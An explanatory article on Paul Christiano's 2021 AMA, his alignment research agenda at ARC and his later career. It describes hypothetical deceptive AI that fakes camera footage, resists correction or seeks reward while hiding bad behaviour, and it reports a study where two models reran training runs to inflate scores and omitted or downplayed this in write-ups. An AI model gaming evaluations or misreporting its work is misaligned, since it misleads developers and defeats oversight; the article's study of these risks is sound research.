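# Paul Christiano's 2021 "Ask Me Anything" thread on alignment research, takeoff and careers

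## Paul Christiano and the question thread of April 2021

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. He trained as a theorist, helped to develop a training method that is now standard for chatbots, and ran a research team at OpenAI until January 2021. Three months later, he posted *AMA* (Christiano, 2021) on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment researchers. In an AMA, short for "ask me anything", the host invites readers to leave questions as comments and answers as many as time allows. Christiano got about 80 questions, on topics ranging from how AI might kill everyone to which city he would move his friends to (probably Seattle).

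### From learning theory to OpenAI

Christiano won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2008, took a mathematics degree at MIT in 2012 and finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017. His field was learning theory, the part of theoretical computer science that asks what a program can provably learn from data, and how much data it needs. He then joined OpenAI and, as Filan (2021) told listeners of the podcast AXRP, ended up running its language model alignment team. (A language model is a program that learns to predict and produce text.)

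The word "try" in the definition of alignment separates what a system is aiming at from how good it is at achieving it. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread the date has made a mistake, but one that understands the request and books whichever flight pays it a commission is misaligned. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that Christiano founded after OpenAI, says on its website that machine learning systems can behave as though they had goals, that people find it hard to understand or control those goals, and that a powerful system could do harm if it were trying to manipulate and deceive. Christiano wanted to keep the question of whose intentions should count separate from the technical work, a position he called "surprisingly controversial".

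Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The first model then produces many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and the reward model allows a modest number of them to guide a very long training run. Christiano was the first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that did much to establish the approach. When a reader asked in 2021 which of his work he was proudest of, one of the two candidates he named was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it.

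A more elaborate idea, inverse reinforcement learning, has the machine work out what people value by watching what they do. Christiano thought you might as well ask people "Is this good?" They will sometimes answer wrongly, but he didn't think any realistic version of inverse reinforcement learning would get those cases right either. He thought it was better to put the effort into helping people give better answers.

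Imitation learning is simpler still. Researchers collect examples of what a person does or says and train a model to imitate them. The model isn't trained to earn high ratings, so it is less likely to learn to flatter a judge. But a model that copies a person is only about as good as that person. RLHF has a similar limit, since raters can't reward good answers if they can't tell them from bad ones.

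Iterated amplification is Christiano's scheme for raising that ceiling. People helped by copies of an AI answer questions that neither could answer alone, and a new model learns from those answers. Suppose an auditor has to say whether a company's accounts hide a loss, and the only model she has can do small jobs reliably and nothing else. She splits the question into five:

- Do the invoices add up to the reported sales?
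- Did the cash arrive?
- Does every loan appear among the debts?
- Has the stock in the warehouse lost value?
- Did money go to firms that the directors own?

Five copies of the model take one part each, and the auditor reads their answers and writes a verdict. She does this for many companies. A new model then trains on the questions and her verdicts, by imitation or with ratings, until it can give in one step the verdict that used to take an auditor and five helpers. In the next round she has five copies of the new model, so she can take on a bigger question, such as whether a group of five companies is shuffling losses among its members. Her answer now draws on the answers to twenty-five small questions, and after ten rounds it would draw on nearly ten million.

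That count assumes that hard questions can be split into easier ones and that each round of training loses nothing. If one small answer in a hundred is wrong, and the verdict depends on all twenty-five, then about 22% of verdicts rest on at least one wrong answer. So the scheme needs a way to catch errors as well as a way to divide labour.

The idealised limit of the process is called HCH, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. In the thread, Joe Collman asked what would happen if that person preferred not to answer the question. Someone with enormous computing power might decide that the world would be better off with some other piece of information, or even a lie, and a model that faithfully learned from such people would learn that too. Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue. He replied that the "person" stands for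 a managed process, much like the contractors who already label training data and argue with staff over the hard cases, and that each of them needs very little creativity or wisdom and makes few decisions about values. Collman was not quite satisfied, and pointed out that anyone who can reply in free text is making a decision about values every time. He seems right about that, but it leaves open whether such small decisions would ever add up to anything dangerous, which Christiano doubted.

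Christiano's second candidate for his proudest work was this whole line of theory. It began with what he called approval-directed agents (roughly, systems that do what their overseer would approve of), continued with iterated amplification, and led to "a clear picture of the limits" of amplification. He wrote that some of the steps had been really hard for him at the time, though nearly all of them now felt obvious.

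### Leaving OpenAI

By that point he wanted to do theory full time. Christiano put his departure down largely to a wish to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment", for which he thought OpenAI was not the best place. He had always expected to go back to that work, and would probably have gone sooner if his colleague Geoffrey Irving had not left first, which landed him with managing the alignment team. (The OpenAI Foundation later wrote that he led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021. His own account suggests that this fits the later years better than the early ones.)

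The reader who asked about this had noticed that several people left OpenAI at around the same time. Christiano was reluctant to speak for the others but said the timing of his own departure was "definitely not a complete coincidence". Many of the people he used to talk to had gone, so he gained less by staying and more by being free to talk to people outside. The departures had also shaken up the company's safety work, and it felt like an unusually good moment for his team to change managers. He added that this last reason might be a rationalisation.

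None of this was a criticism of his team's work. He had stayed as long as he had because he wanted OpenAI to have a strong group applying the best available alignment methods to its most advanced models. He thought such a group would be useful however hard alignment turned out to be. If it is only moderately hard, the most likely way to fail is to do sloppy work when it matters, and a practised team is the best protection. If it is very hard and needs big new ideas, somebody still has to test those ideas on real systems and adopt them. The team continued under Jan Leike, and Christiano still thought OpenAI was a good place for people who liked that kind of work.

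He spent the months after January planning, doing some theory and taking time off. On 26 April he announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for alignment research, on the Alignment Forum. The version on his own blog, *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021), is dated the next day. Christiano was ARC's only researcher. In the thread he guessed that he would hire perhaps two researchers that year and, if things went well, double the staff every year or two after that.

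### How the thread ran

Christiano posted the invitation on 28 April, two days after the announcement, and set aside Friday 30 April and Saturday 1 May for the answers. He promised to spend at least a day on them. When he started, he wrote that he vaguely hoped to say something in reply to every question, "but we'll see". The thread on the Alignment Forum reached 144 comments, including follow-ups.

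Many of the questioners were alignment researchers, and several argued with Christiano. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how likely a trillionfold increase in computing power would be to bring about transformative AI, and continued the discussion after Christiano gave an estimate. Neel Nanda asked why so few people had written concrete stories of how AI might lead to catastrophe, and Rohin Shah joined in when it became clear that Nanda and Christiano meant different things by "threat model". Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt defended their research after Christiano criticised it. When Christiano requested a way to type above a quotation on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka explained how to do it with the site's existing features.

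Readers asked about a wide range of subjects, including vaccine trials, whether we live in a simulation, and his favourite and least favourite mathematical objects. He chose Irit Dinur's proof of a theorem about checking proofs by reading only a small part of them as his favourite and Chaitin's constant as his least favourite, though he took the latter back later in the thread. Someone also asked whether he would go on the podcast AXRP, whose host, Filan, was supposedly "too polite to ask". Filan published the interview in December.

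Christiano left a fair number of questions unanswered, including ones about his best critic, the most common wrong intuition among alignment researchers, the people he admired, and where he got his research insights apart from his own work. He may have skipped these out of tact, since most would have required him to name or judge colleagues, or he may simply have run out of time, since he also skipped a question about which novels had influenced him. Some of the gaps matter less because he answered similar questions. He did not say what a 17-year-old should do to become the next Paul Christiano, but he did advise a college student who was good at mathematics. He also did not pick out the most significant alignment research of the previous five years, though he answered a very similar question about the previous ten.

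Christiano asked readers to treat his answers with caution. "In this AMA all of my thoughts are half-baked," he wrote, before giving his opinion of other people's research programmes, some of which he did not know well. He described one set of probabilities as made up on the spot. When a reader asked for a date by which he expected transformative AI, he gave one, said it probably didn't match what he had told somebody else earlier in the thread, and left both answers in place, "inconsistencies preserved to give a sense for stability". His numbers are best read as very noisy first guesses. His broader views were steadier. He guessed that he now disagreed with about 5% of what he had said in two long podcast interviews in 2018 and 2019, and felt ambivalent about another 5%.

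LessWrong's moderators later curated the thread, selecting it for wider attention. The moderator who announced this couldn't remember the site ever curating an AMA before, and explained that they chose this one because it was full of small insights and fragments of ideas that might otherwise not be written up properly for a long time. Christiano was less enthusiastic about the format. He supposed that a researcher might spend 5–10% of their time on public communication and about 1% of that time on something like an AMA, which came to one thread of this size about every four years. Even that felt to him like a slight overestimate, although he thought a few more AMAs from alignment researchers would be good. He considered one-to-one conversation with other researchers far more valuable than any kind of broadcast.

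### His posts since 2021

ARC grew, and in 2022 it also began testing whether new AI models had dangerous abilities. The team that did this became a separate non-profit, METR, in December 2023. Around this time, Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in 2023 he joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce.

In April 2024 he joined the US government as head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he worked there on evaluating advanced models, including their abilities relevant to national security, and on ways to reduce the risks.

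Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he wrote that his main task for the next six months would be advancing ARC's research on explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour. He kept his government post for one day a week.

A month later he also returned to OpenAI, this time in a board role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, however, he became a full board member only at the foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs and which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Because his government employer evaluates models from OpenAI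 and other developers, he recuses himself in his government role from everything to do with OpenAI and from evaluations of any company's models.

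## Christiano's research bet and its results, 2021 to 2026

In the 2021 thread, a reader asked Christiano which important truth very few people around him accepted. He couldn't think of a secret one, but he did disagree with his colleagues about his own work. He was looking for an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that "really looks on paper like it should just work", and he put the chance that anyone could develop one at about 50-50. He said his colleagues didn't think success sounded likely but were excited for him to try.

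The estimate was for success "on paper", and was not a forecast that AI had even odds of turning out safe. A month earlier, in *My research methodology* (2021), he had given a range of 25–50% for roughly the same thing, and added that even a very good algorithm would need far more applied work afterwards than the theory had taken. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments mattered.

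### Propose an algorithm, then break it

Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a training method that avoids this however neural networks turn out to work internally. To test a method, he tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system, or one so much weaker than its rivals that nobody would use it. If he finds a story, he fills in details to see whether it still makes sense. If the story does, he changes the method or drops it and starts again.

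In a simple version of learning from human feedback, an AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video it expects them to rate highest. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows fake footage, which gets a higher rating than anything real. Christiano didn't know whether this would happen in practice, but it was consistent with everything he knew, and that was enough for him to look for another algorithm.

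Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants to point out what they have missed. In the failure story, the AI being trained knows things that the assistants can't work out. It learned its model of the world through an enormous search during training, and nobody can break that search into pieces small enough for an assistant to repeat. The model predicts useful things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. A developer who refuses to use those predictions falls behind competitors, but one who uses them can't check whether the unseen code is about to take over the cameras.

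His next candidate, imitative generalisation, searches only for models of the world that people can understand. As a possible failure, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates everything atom by atom and reads its predictions off the simulation, so that nothing in training rewards it for connecting atoms to things people care about. This scenario proved implausible because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. A less extreme scenario, in which the AI's model is merely alien to people, remained plausible, so he went back to repairing the algorithm.

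Rohin Shah asked in the comments how Christiano knew when a failure story was good enough to act on. He replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. This very low bar makes the work fast, because inventing one way for a method to fail is much easier than predicting how networks will behave. The Alignment Research Center has acknowledged on its website that the approach may completely miss methods that work only because realistic models have some helpful structure.

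The search can end well in two ways. Either Christiano has a precise algorithm that nobody can break and that somebody should build, or the failure stories combine into one explanation of why alignment is impossible in the worst case. Much of his optimism came from theoretical computer science, where he found it surprisingly common either to solve a problem or to learn clearly why you can't. He acknowledged that the analogy is weak because nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world the way a theorist can write down every edge of a troublesome graph.

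Another commenter objected to Christiano's description of egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure, arguing that it is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything. Christiano changed the wording but kept the intuition. He argued that if unzipping a file makes your computer send your keystrokes to a stranger, that may be the default for carelessly written software, but you would still expect careful programmers to be able to prevent it. The commenter answered a similar comparison, with bridges, by saying that nobody could yet sketch a bridge that would stay up. The real disagreement seems to be about whether anyone can yet outline a workable approach to alignment, and intuitions about software can't settle that.

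The method also reflects a mistake Christiano made between 2012 and 2014, when he dismissed imitation learning and more or less gave up on machine learning approaches altogether. He noticed the mistake only when he tried to write down carefully why those approaches were doomed. When a reader asked about his main research error, he said he had regretted "basically every time" he had avoided a solution because it felt like cheating. Often such a solution really didn't count, but he needed to know exactly why.

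He preferred asking people "Is this good?" to inferring their values from behaviour, which fits the same rule because asking is the plain option. His median guess was that 10 to 20 ideas the size of inverse reinforcement learning stood between the field and reliably safe human-level AI, but he saw a significant chance that the number was zero and a significant chance that it was very high.

### Starting with low stakes

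Christiano first worked on a restricted version of the problem. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he called a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions has little effect, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. Developers can then train a system on the decisions it actually faces. If the world changes, the system does badly until they retrain it, but the total damage stays small.

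He gave this a mathematical form. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before new data reaches the system, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to be at most about ρk√T. Suppose a program handles refunds, can lose at most $10 on each, and learns from each mistake 100 refunds later. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound over a million refunds is $1 million, or $1 per refund. Over 100 million refunds it is $10 million, or 10 cents per refund. If a single decision could lose everything, the bound would be useless, so catastrophes need separate treatment.

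Once good data and constant retraining are taken care of, the remaining problem is finding the right objective to train on. Christiano thought solving it would also help with catastrophes later, because a good objective probably requires knowing what the model knows. The easier problem is still dangerous, because a society whose institutions change only in tiny steps could get into terrible trouble through thousands of steps nobody understands. In the thread he said that no interesting part of alignment was solved, except perhaps the low-stakes case with AIs weaker than people, "though even then not quite".

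### The plan for adoption, and the people inside HCH

ARC's theory of change was to find an algorithm that works well in practice and could be adopted by labs immediately, then publish it, talk to people at the labs, help implement it, and advise anyone pressing a lab to take alignment seriously. Christiano thought that even if adoption proved difficult, researchers would be better off with one proposal they all felt good about.

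He could also imagine the work doing harm, most likely by crowding out people who would have done it better. He thought it less likely that alignment techniques would make risky AI arrive sooner by making it more useful. But for anyone making a serious effort to do good, he thought the possibility that the work wouldn't matter was usually a much more important concern.

Joe Collman worried that the people inside HCH might prefer not to answer the question, which directly challenged the plan's main ingredient. He argued that even if people answer diligently during training, an accurate model of them will learn how their effort depends on what they think of the question. He expected everyone, including altruists, to "have their price". If people gave straight answers only to avoid being removed from the project, the AI would be learning from people who were partly deceptive.

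Besides pointing out that each person makes few value judgements, Christiano replied that real people would be working on real training examples. A model that tried to bribe or threaten them would make their job unpleasant, and they would report it and mark it down. He also distinguished careless work, which managers can monitor, from errors that turn the whole system against its users. Collman answered that he was thinking less of extortion than of persuasion, which is a good answer because a rater who has been persuaded has nothing to report. Christiano had already described nearly the same remaining danger, that outputs could be optimised so heavily that they lead people to behave badly, but he didn't think the people's own motives were a large part of it.

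### From latent knowledge to explanations

ARC's first technical report, in December 2021, took up the failure story in which an AI has knowledge that people can't access. It called the problem of getting a model to tell you what it knows eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people see only through cameras. The AI's internal model of the world may register that a thief has swapped the diamond for a picture held in front of the lens. Developers could train a second component to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which they know the answer. But two different components would do equally well in that training. One reports what the AI knows, and the other reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. They differ only when the cameras mislead people, and the developers have no correct answers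 for those cases.

ARC then looked for a way to tell the two apart by how they work. By 2023 Christiano was working on a new proof system for explaining models' behaviour, according to the notes to an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*. ARC's explanations are mathematical objects that a computer would build while the model trains, and they aren't meant for people to read. Suppose the explanation of why the diamond usually appears on screen involves a locked vault. If today's picture has a different cause, the system could raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the thief did. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It also hoped to use explanations to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to show up in tests.

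This work rested on a belief that surprising mathematical facts have explanations not much longer than the facts. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, but mathematicians find a short argument for it convincing. Primes thin out slowly, so if neighbouring numbers are prime more or less independently, the pairs never stop. ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments that would also work on neural networks.

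David Matolcsi worked on this from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. His main objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) concerns facts that a network has picked up from its data. The full explanation of why a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" is in American history, and nobody expects to find it in the network. So researchers have to accept some regularities as given when they explain a network's behaviour. But if they may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to", they have assumed that the danger doesn't exist.

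Nor did Matolcsi see how a computer would know where to spend its effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that links them through gravity is better by most standards. It also means rediscovering Newton, at a cost that could exceed that of training the model, before the search ever gets to deception. He reported that ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, and his own figure was much lower. (His criticism has no bearing on the evaluations team that became METR, whose work was entirely separate.)

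Jacob Hilton, then at ARC and now its vice-president of research, replied that a formal framework for explaining networks would probably be useful even if the larger plan changed. After some discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic application would have to deal with facts learned from data.

Christiano gave the critique a bolder answer in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and it accepts brute facts only about data from outside. It would therefore have to derive a chess program's dependence on its queen from the rules and the two players' networks. A trillion-parameter network should need a single explanation of about a trillion parameters, with extra calculation to work out any of the endless unimportant details when someone asks about them. A method that prefers simple facts should distinguish "Obama" from "the model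 is nice", because the first is a simple fact about the data and the second is about as complicated as the model. This answer removes some of the vagueness that Matolcsi complained about, but it also makes the early steps harder, as Christiano himself said, and ARC hasn't completed those steps.

### Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

The newer approach rests on the Matching Sampling Principle, which ARC has developed since 2025. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some method can estimate this average from the weights alone, at least as accurately and with the same amount of compute. Accuracy here is averaged over random networks of that type.

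A single artificial neuron shows how this can be possible. It multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and a line of algebra gives the average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Getting within about 1% of that by sampling would typically take some 21,000 runs. In a real network, the neurons in one layer share inputs, so their outputs are related, and the next layer combines them again. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer's distribution with a set of numbers (averages, spreads, relationships between neurons and finer features) and uses them to work out the same numbers for the next layer. Including more of these numbers usually makes the estimate more accurate.

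In ARC's June 2026 paper *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer called this algorithm one of the crown jewels of the approach. It beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network, with random weights and bell-curve inputs, so ARC has shown this result on untrained networks. Hilton has described related methods for other random problems, such as counting the solutions to randomly generated logic puzzles. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have launched a contest to improve the estimates for random perceptrons.

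Under Winer's rule, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that the behaviour you haven't seen resembles the behaviour you have. He illustrated this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to −40. Sampling gives an average of −0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the scores should balance, so it treats the unchecked scores as adding up to zero and divides −40 by the full billion, which gives almost exactly zero. This could go badly wrong if the scores weren't independent, but ARC claims that some further argument would then correct the estimate.

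The method is meant to bring the same caution to AI, because a deceptive model could behave well on every input its developers try. In Winer's pipeline, a computer monitors the model's training, records structure as it forms, and passes that record to the estimator as advice. The estimator then calculates the probability of a catastrophe over the inputs the model will meet, and developers train the model to lower that probability. The monitoring has to happen during training because inspecting a finished network could be hopeless. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's workings might be hidden in the same way.

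Most of the pipeline is still missing. Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC had spent very little time on real-world data or on deciding what the system should be aligned to. Nobody had managed to turn anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, and work on it was mostly on hold.

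### The case for returning

Christiano went back to ARC two months later anyway. In *Returning to ARC* he argued that existing alignment methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. Efforts to shape what models learn might all fail together if capable models always end up pursuing whatever training rewards. Monitoring might fail once people can't recognise a malicious plan even when an AI points it out. Better detection helps only if developers can act on what they find. Slowing down would probably give them months or years, in the middle of a crisis, so he wanted somebody to prepare a backup before then.

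He described ARC's backup as two bets. He thought it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gave less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimated that its work would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current value, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. The 10% is not comparable with his 50% estimate from 2021, which was the chance that a convincing algorithm can be found at all, because it is the chance that one organisation finishes a particular plan before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano thought there was a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months if the new bet fails, and he counted this in its favour.

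One commenter asked how current methods could "scale" to superintelligence when, by Christiano's own account, they don't align current models. Christiano replied that he counted a method as breaking down when developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Present systems don't take over, and he thought developers could push existing methods much harder. He considered one of the main arguments against his own project to be that, in most futures, existing methods may be adequate in principle and people may simply apply them badly.

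Another commenter doubted that alignment can be found by looking inside a network, because the same act can be helpful or manipulative depending on who asked for it, why, and what happens next, and no amount of detail about the weights settles that. Christiano didn't answer this comment, but he told someone else that ARC was starting with computations whose meaning is exact, and that his ideas for pointing at things in the world were "far from a complete story". In a discussion of chess programs, he explained how far he hoped to get without settling such questions. ARC's tools would never report that a program wasn't trying to win, but they would estimate a lower chance of it winning the games in which it wasn't trying. Similarly, when a model starts to seize power, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump. Detecting this in a model that could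 also fool the investigators would need more work.

When asked which models ARC would study, Christiano said ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks. He said success on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, would be a huge milestone. One of the networks has 432 parameters.

In November he was no more confident in anyone else's approach. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is compatible with his August estimate, because several methods together can do better than any one. Patel says the hope is that AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving. In August Christiano had warned that AI's conceptual research might still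 be "slop" at that point, and had given this as a reason for people to do some of the thinking now.

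## Other research programmes and advice to newcomers

A reader asked Christiano how three other mathematical programmes compared with the research he liked best. He put Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda first, agent foundations next and causal incentives last, with only modest gaps between them.

### Three mathematical programmes

Kosoy tries to prove theorems about agents that learn. Much of the standard theory assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent starts with, and that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Her work on infra-Bayesianism drops the first assumption by having the agent plan for the worst case within a set of probability distributions. She has also studied traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo.

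Christiano liked Kosoy's programme because it states problems precisely and proves things about them. He didn't expect to use its algorithms directly, since they need either a reward that captures what people want or an exact imitation of a person. Exact imitation isn't practical, and any way of getting a good enough reward would solve other parts of alignment too. He hoped that researchers would still learn something useful from the work, because the formal problems contain some of the real difficulties. He rated the programme below more directly applicable work, "though not by a huge factor", and recognised that other people already considered it directly applicable. By 2025 Kosoy was leading a small research group, CORAL, on the same agenda.

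Agent foundations is the study of what an ideal reasoner or agent is in mathematical terms. The best-known group working on it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. One result of this research, the logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Another, the Cartesian frame, describes an agent as a table whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are what the rest of the world might do, and whose cells are the outcomes. Christiano sometimes used such ideas as examples when thinking about a messy system, but he would have much preferred work that was "going for the throat". In 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team and turned to policy and public communication.

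Researchers in the causal incentives programme draw diagrams of cause and effect to find out what an agent has reason to influence. FHI, an Oxford research institute, dates the working group to late 2020 and names Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt as its founders. Suppose an app is rewarded for clicks on the posts it chooses, and the posts change a reader's opinions, which affect what the reader clicks on. The diagram then has a path from the app's choice through the opinions to its reward, so the app has an incentive to control the opinions. If developers instead reward the app for the clicks they would expect from a reader whose opinions never changed, the path disappears. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that developers can do this without understanding the system's inner workings.

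Christiano thought developers should apply this analysis to the systems they deploy, but he doubted that it could contribute much to a safety case. Most useful systems will have some troubling incentive to control things, so developers can't reject every system that has one. They would need to know in detail how a particular agent responds to its incentives, and by then the general framework might add little. The framework also missed important cases, such as a pair of programs in which one predicts the world and the other chooses its actions to get good predictions from the first. The pair has an incentive to manipulate the world that the diagrams couldn't easily express.

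A member of the group replied that he basically agreed on the facts but was more hopeful. He said nobody could remove every control incentive. For particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, he wanted to prove either how to remove the incentive to control them or why that is impossible under realistic assumptions. He thought an impossibility proof would also be useful, because it would be a reason to shift effort to other approaches. He conceded that the group had done little on safety in the past year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's PhDs. The group was also working on diagrams with several agents, which would cover the two programs.

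Since then the programme has moved towards working out how an agent models the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Jon Richens and Everitt about agents that keep doing well when somebody changes how their environment works. A thermostat would fail if you rewired its switch to an air conditioner, because it would go on cooling a cold room. An agent that coped with every rewiring would have to track which mechanism does what, and the theorem shows how to recover an approximate causal model from its choices. For instance, you can offer it a treatment with an unknown cure rate and an alternative whose rate you control, and see at what rate it switches. If the agent always comes within δ of the best possible result, the error in the recovered model has a bound that shrinks to zero as δ does.

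*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related result for agents that can pursue many goals. But the approach has limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much we can infer about an agent's behaviour in new settings from its past behaviour, assuming that it acts on a causal model of the world. This work goes some way towards the detailed understanding that Christiano asked for, but knowing an agent's beliefs about the world isn't enough to know its goals.

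### Two neglected problems

Another reader asked what important alignment work nobody was seriously doing. Christiano named two problems in robustness, the effort to make models behave acceptably on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, but warned that he worked on neither.

One other research programme was the theory of verification. Let x be an input, f(x) a model's response, and A a judge that decides whether the response is acceptable. Ordinary training finds an f for which A(x, f(x)) holds on most inputs in a sample. Christiano wanted ways to learn an f for which it holds on every input, including those nobody thinks to try. A would itself be a neural network, because nobody can write a formula for "acceptable". Many researchers doubted that a network could serve as the specification. Christiano thought this doubt was reasonable, and it was part of his reason for starting with low-stakes alignment.

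The problem also can't be solved for every A. A judge could require each response to contain the password to an encrypted file, and no practical f would satisfy it. The cases that matter should be easier, since a model can usually avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. But Christiano knew of no adequate definition of "easy" that didn't refer to the specific danger, a model that behaves well until it has a chance to gain by behaving badly.

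Christiano found little encouragement in existing methods. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest, starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every later neuron. If a neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, and both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the total lies between 6.3 and 7.7. The ranges get looser with each layer because the method ignores how neurons vary together. Yet it was competitive with more sophisticated methods at proving that a network withstands small changes to its input, so he suspected that those methods weren't dealing with the hard part either. He thought theorists could at least show which approaches were dead ends. ARC's later plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is a more modest form of verification, because it doesn't require a guarantee for every input.

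The other neglected problem he named came from a contest on unrestricted adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input designed to fool a model, and most research allows the attacker only tiny changes to an ordinary picture. In the contest, attackers could submit any picture that people agreed was clearly a bird or a bicycle, and a defender lost if their model confidently mixed up the two even once. Christiano thought most researchers were too intimidated to attempt a serious defence, though he allowed that they might be right to be. One would need far more labelled data and other large, unglamorous investments, and he wanted "someone just trying to get it done".

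### Where safety researchers disagree

When a reader asked what mainly divides safety researchers, Christiano gave the first three questions that came to mind:

- Do models learn to look good to the person training them, in a way that becomes dangerous in new situations, or do they learn simply to do what that person wants?
- How alien will their knowledge be? People may be able to follow it with some effort, or it may quickly go completely beyond them.
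- How much time will people have to adapt as AI improves, how fast can they do it, and will the problems resemble the ones they can foresee now?

Christiano had noticed that more experimentally minded researchers tended to be optimistic about alien knowledge and about handling problems as they arise. Their intuitions were coherent, but nobody had written them up well. His own recent theoretical work had made him more worried about models that tell people what they want to hear.

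By 2026 he also worried that a model punished for bad behaviour might keep seeking reward and just get better at avoiding the punishment. In *Returning to ARC* he wrote that the evidence of the last few years had only made this look more likely. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found something similar on a smaller scale when their research group, Epoch AI, asked models to invent a training method. Two struggling models reran nearly identical training runs until luck improved their scores, and their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model, but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye couldn't say how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. This is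 far from a takeover attempt, but anyone who trusted the write-ups would have believed in progress that hadn't happened.

### Christiano's career advice in 2021

Christiano advised junior researchers to learn machine learning reasonably deeply and to learn subjects such as algorithms, economics and learning theory more broadly and shallowly. He thought they should be able to implement algorithms and run experiments. He also wanted them to have done research in some vaguely relevant area, where they had proved a few things or struggled with a problem until they solved it.

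Christiano had spent three to six months teaching himself machine learning, and recommended about the same to others. He had gained a lot from research in neighbouring subjects, but guessed that most people should concentrate on what they wanted to achieve and learn the rest as they needed it.

For a college student who was unusually good at mathematics, Christiano suggested plenty of machine learning courses, some learning theory, a few extra statistics courses and personal projects that teach you to make things work. He considered learning theory the most relevant part of theoretical computer science. He thought cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory were good practice in making fuzzy ideas precise, but much less useful for the effort involved. He also suggested that the student think seriously about alignment, but spend only a minority of their self-directed time on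 it if they had no mentor.

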